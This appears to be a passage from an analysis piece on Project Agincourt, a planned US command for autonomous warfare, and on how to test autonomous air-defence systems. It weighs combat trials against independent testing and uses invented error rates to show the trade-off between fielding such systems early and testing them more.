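Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to set up a new command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that the military would expand or cut systems based on how they performed in competitions, exercises and combat. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, they promised that new systems would "not be declared ready on paper", but their letter doesn't say when operational testing will begin.

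Using a drone in combat is a good way to find out whether it works. Claims on paper are easy to make, and combat includes enemy software and tactics that no test range can reproduce. West and Strasiser wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", as The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* reports.

Limited combat use is a poor way to find rare failures. A system that makes a wrongful engagement once in every 5,000 decisions has a 90% chance of getting through 500 combat decisions without one. If the military then expanded its use to 1,000 decisions a day, it would make a wrongful engagement about every five days. Combat also doesn't reliably show whether a decision was correct, because nobody may learn whose aircraft a missile hit until days later, if at all.

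Another concern is whether the testers are independent. The National Law Review lists a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, so the people judging a system may also be the people using it. They could see its faults more clearly than an outside office would, but they could also have a reason to overlook some of them. The Senate committee's draft defence act would similarly give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing.

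### What delay costs

The case for fielding early is strongest when the existing defence is failing. Suppose an army has 20 batteries, and autonomous mode would save ten lives a month across them compared with having operators approve every launch. The batteries make 30,000 decisions a month, and each wrongful firing kills a crew of two.

| Error rate (invented) | Wrongful firings a month | Deaths they cause | Lives saved, after subtracting those deaths |
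|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 12 | −2 |

At the lowest of these rates, more than nine people would die for each month that further testing delayed fielding. At the highest, fielding would kill more people than it saved, and the army would discover this from its own losses. The commander has to know whether the battery's error rate is above or below 1 in 6,000. A run of 18,000 decisions without an error would show with 95% confidence that it is below, while the developers' original claim would require 30,000.

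The urgent need justifies a weaker standard, but not skipping the tests. Simulating 18,000 decisions would take only hours, but validating the simulator would take much longer. An army that couldn't wait could run the batteries in shadow mode during validation, provided operators can still keep up with the attacks.
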